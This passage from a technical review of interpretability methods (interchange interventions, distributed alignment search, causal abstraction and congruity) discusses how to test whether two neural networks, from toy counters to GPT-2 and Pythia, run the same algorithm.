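3. Overwrite the first k coordinates of one network's rotated state with the other's, undo the rotation, and let the network continue.
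4. Adjust the rotations until the receiver behaves as the sender would have. Include swaps in both directions and swaps between two runs of the same network.
5. Measure accuracy on new inputs and report the worst direction.

If h₁ is the receiver's state and h₂ the sender's, the new state is

R₁⁻¹[(I − D)R₁h₁ + DR₂h₂]

where D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the k coordinates to be copied and zeros elsewhere. Swaps within one network encourage the rotation to separate the activity that affects behaviour from the rest.

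P and Q cannot pass this test. To pass, copying P's state into Q would have to push Q's output towards "even" when P's state is 1 and towards "odd" when it is −1, whatever state Q was in before. The push depends linearly on the part of Q's state that remains. Q's four states add up to zero, so the pushes do too, and they cannot all be in the right direction. If the map included an added constant, copying from P into Q would succeed, as it did with stitching.

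Grant tested MAS mainly on small networks that had learned to count. In the main task, a network reads between 1 and 20 items and a trigger, then must produce one response per item and stop. For two gated recurrent networks with different starting weights, swaps worked well for both the input embeddings and the hidden states. RSA gave the embeddings a low score, but the disagreement is partly an artefact of this version of RSA, which compared the ranks of the distances. With ordinary correlation, the score rose almost to its maximum.

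RSA and CKA disagreed with MAS in the opposite way when Grant compared a recurrent network with a two-layer transformer. Both scores suggested that the hidden states were similar, but swapping them between the networks had little success. Earlier work had shown that such transformers recount the items at every step, like the hypothetical transformer compared with P earlier, so overwriting a hidden state does not affect later steps as it would in a recurrent network. This is strong evidence that the two networks count differently, a difference that does not show up in the geometry of their hidden states.

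Stitching was more lenient here too. A stitch that passed on only two coordinates made one recurrent network behave almost perfectly on another's activity, whereas MAS needed about four. MAS can also test one kind of information at a time. Grant trained recurrent networks to respond with the full count, the count modulo 4, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of three. Swaps within each network could isolate a number, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, so these networks apparently encode numbers differently.

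Grant also fine-tuned copies of a small DeepSeek language model to be toxic or nontoxic. Swaps between two toxic copies succeeded more often than swaps between a toxic and a nontoxic copy, but Grant found no significant difference between these mixed swaps and swaps between two nontoxic copies. MAS still cannot guarantee that a swap leaves out irrelevant activity.

### Testing both networks against one algorithm

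A successful swap shows that two networks' states are interchangeable, but not what algorithm the networks run. To identify the algorithm, one can write down a candidate and test each network against it, using the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network's activity, and changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable.

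The usual test is an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, the base, but replace part of its activity with the value it takes on another input, the source. We make the corresponding change in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "a and b", where each input is 0 or 1. It has two hidden units:

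h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b

h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the algorithm stores a and b separately before combining them. The base is a = 0, b = 1, and the source is a = 1, b = 1. Copying a from the source changes the algorithm's answer to "true". Copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false", and the test fails.

But the hidden units are only a 20-degree rotation of the inputs. If we undo the rotation, the first coordinate is a itself, and copying it always gives the right answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations by gradient descent. It keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts the rotation to make their outputs agree after each swap.

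Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks that compare two pairs of objects and report whether both pairs match or both differ. An algorithm that first checks whether each pair matches reached 100% interchange accuracy in the first layer, while the best alignment with unrotated neurons reached 73%. An algorithm that just stores the first object stayed near the chance level of 50%, so DAS can reject a wrong proposal.

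A network can score perfectly against one algorithm while running a different one. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 100% against an algorithm with a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation split that variable almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The network had apparently stored both words without yet computing the relation between them.

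To compare P and Q this way, we would test both against the same algorithm. If the algorithm's variable is the parity, both score 100%, since we can swap P's only unit or Q's two circle units. P also scores 100% against an algorithm that stores the count modulo 4, even though that algorithm is by definition not a causal abstraction of P, which has only two states for the variable's four values. P still scores 100% because the accuracy depends only on the outputs, and counts 0 and 2 lead to the same outputs whatever inputs follow. Interchange accuracy therefore does not detect this difference between P and Q.

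### Maps that do the algorithm's work

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as text strings are.
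- Different inputs always produce different hidden states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the argument is that each hidden state identifies its input, so the map can turn the state into the values the algorithm's variables have for that input. A swap then creates a new combination of values, which the map can send back to a hidden state that leads to the algorithm's answer, since such a state always exists. The algorithm's computation therefore happens in the map rather than in the network.

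P does not meet the second condition, because many different strings put it in the same state. A network that fully merges states during training does not meet it either, and van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks approximately did this. Untrained transformers almost always meet it if they compute with unlimited precision, so the objection is more serious for language models.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training can find such maps. They replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network and repeated the experiment with pairs of objects. With rotations, accuracy for the algorithm that checks each pair dropped sharply in the third layer, but with nonlinear maps it was almost perfect in every layer. The nonlinear maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network.

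They tested language models on indirect object identification. If a text introduces Ann and Ben and then has Ann give a drink to someone, the model should name Ben. Nonlinear maps aligned a simple algorithm for this task almost perfectly with untrained Pythia models of every size tested. They also partly aligned it with fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can do the task. A high score with a flexible map can therefore be meaningless even when the theorem does not apply.

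Two results limit the objection in practice. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. Accuracy for the algorithm that stores only the first object also stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, probably because these were not powerful enough. With rotations, accuracy followed the model's progress more closely, improving as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task. But it sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may contribute some of the solution.

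### Many explanations of one network

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or (XOR), they found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network that perfectly reproduce its behaviour on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates.

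They also worked in the reverse direction, starting with two stated algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. These matches used the network's own neurons without any trained map, so banning nonlinear maps would not have removed them.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to stated algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

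The totals exaggerate how many different algorithms fit, because Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from such toy networks. Still, the results weaken any comparison that relies on a single stated algorithm, because two networks can match it perfectly while one or both match a rival algorithm equally well.

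Méloux and colleagues ask whether this matters. Several explanations may be equally useful for predicting or controlling a network. Claiming that two networks run the same algorithm requires more, because we have to specify which differences between explanations count as differences in algorithm.

### Restricting the maps and testing them on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply to Sutter and colleagues. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any program if computation is defined loosely. Geiger and colleagues hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps. They accept that an unrestricted map still gives a kind of control over the network, but deny that it explains much.

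They judge an explanation by whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs. Suppose a child or a network can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If it does this by checking each pair and then comparing the results, it should also succeed with arrows once it can tell up from down. A map fitted to the states for shapes and faces may give no reason to expect success with arrows. Sutter and colleagues ran a check of this kind with unfamiliar names, and their nonlinear maps failed it.

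Restricting the maps to linear ones is plausible, because later layers can easily read linearly encoded information. But the restriction can exclude variables that a network uses. The reply cites small recurrent networks that store a sequence by adding vectors, where a vector's direction gives the symbol and its magnitude gives the position. No linear map separates these positions. The authors know of no confirmed case of a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

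The class of maps therefore plays the same role as the invariances of a similarity measure. If the class is too broad, the test is unsound and may match networks that run different algorithms; if it is too narrow, the test is incomplete and may miss networks that run the same one. Testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorised its training data, but it cannot reveal a variable that none of the permitted maps can extract.

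### Congruity

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) comes closest to certifying that two networks share an algorithm, and its method doesn't require anyone to state that algorithm. The paper defines an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail. It counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

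Nobody can list every implementation, so their procedure samples some:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts that do not affect how it does the task.
2. Ask whether the first network's activity is closer to its own variant than to the second network. Score 1 if it is, or if there is a tie, and 0 otherwise.
3. Do the same for the second network, and add the two scores.
4. Repeat with new variants and average the total.

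Closeness here means how well a linear map can predict each network's activity from the other's. If the average total is t, the result is

congruity = 1 − |t − 1|

When two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to the other than to its own variant about half the time. Each score then averages 0.5, and t and congruity are both 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, t is 2 and congruity is 0.

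This formula can give a false pass. Suppose the first network's variants all stay very close to it, while the second network's variants all differ from the second network more than the first network does. The first score is then always 1 and the second always 0, so congruity is a perfect 1 even though neither comparison is close to 50/50. Reporting the two scores separately would expose the problem.

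The first test used a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions and compiled them into transformers. Four sort the list and check it in different ways, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two count or look for duplicates. For each solution, Sun and Toneva trained 100 variants to respond to interventions as the original program would. The variants had between two and six layers and very different widths, and all were at least 96% accurate.

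Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The procedure therefore detected a broad difference in method across many architectures. The earlier benchmarks did not test whether geometric measures could do this. The score of 0.43 is reasonable if sorting counts as a shared part of the algorithm, but it also means that anyone setting a pass mark would have to decide how much of the algorithm must be shared.

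The second test compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering components outside its known circuit, then measured activity on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them, although the models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters.

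This agrees with the earlier circuit studies, but the test can't separate differences in algorithm from other differences between model families. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, and a measure sensitive only to these differences would give a similar pattern. Some pairs across families were more congruent than expected, and Sun and Toneva do not know why. A harder test would include two models from one family with different circuits, or models from different families with the same circuit.

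Absolute scores are also hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next word and naming a word's part of speech, and found a congruity of 0.48 over all tokens, slightly higher than the average between different sorting algorithms.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

Sun and Toneva also prove two bounds that connect similar activity to equivalent interpretations. Let E be the distance between the two sets of implementations, measured as the furthest that any implementation in one set lies from the other set. Let d be the linear distance between the two networks' activity. In simplified form, the bounds are

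E ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + 2ω + s

E ≥ (d − s)/(L + 1)

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the greatest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation. The term s combines the difference between the networks' outputs with the errors in linearly predicting each network's activity from its outputs and its outputs from its activity. The constant L limits how much a small change in a circuit can change the recorded activity, and ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from that activity.

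The first bound, the sufficient condition, guarantees that similar activity implies similar interpretations only if the κ terms and the errors are small. But κ is large whenever an interpretation has very different implementations, and Sun and Toneva note that their own variants for the list task differ substantially. In such cases, the bound would permit a large difference between two networks' interpretations even if their activity matched exactly.

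The second bound gives the necessary condition that if two interpretations are equivalent, d must be small unless s or L is large. This bound cannot show that P and Q differ. Suppose Q's gain is 1 and we record its raw state as the activity. Q outputs only the parity, which doesn't help predict its position on the circle, and the resulting error makes s at least as large as the distance between P and Q.

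Both bounds also assume a fixed set of permitted maps from circuits to interpretations, so the guarantee depends on which maps are permitted. If every map is permitted, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies, κ becomes as large as possible, and the first bound is useless.

The procedure for making variants determines the level of abstraction. If we can change only Q's unused third unit, every variant of Q still counts modulo 4, and P is not one of them. If we can also merge states that give the same future outputs, P becomes a variant of Q. The experimenter chooses between these procedures before computing congruity, so congruity cannot be used to make that choice.

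Making valid variants also requires some knowledge of how each network works. Sun and Toneva point out that this need not include the full circuit, since standard methods can quickly identify individual components whose removal has no effect. But two components may each be dispensable only while the other remains, so changing both could alter the algorithm. This risk was smaller in the language-model test because earlier researchers had already mapped the circuits, but choosing the variants also depended on having those circuits.
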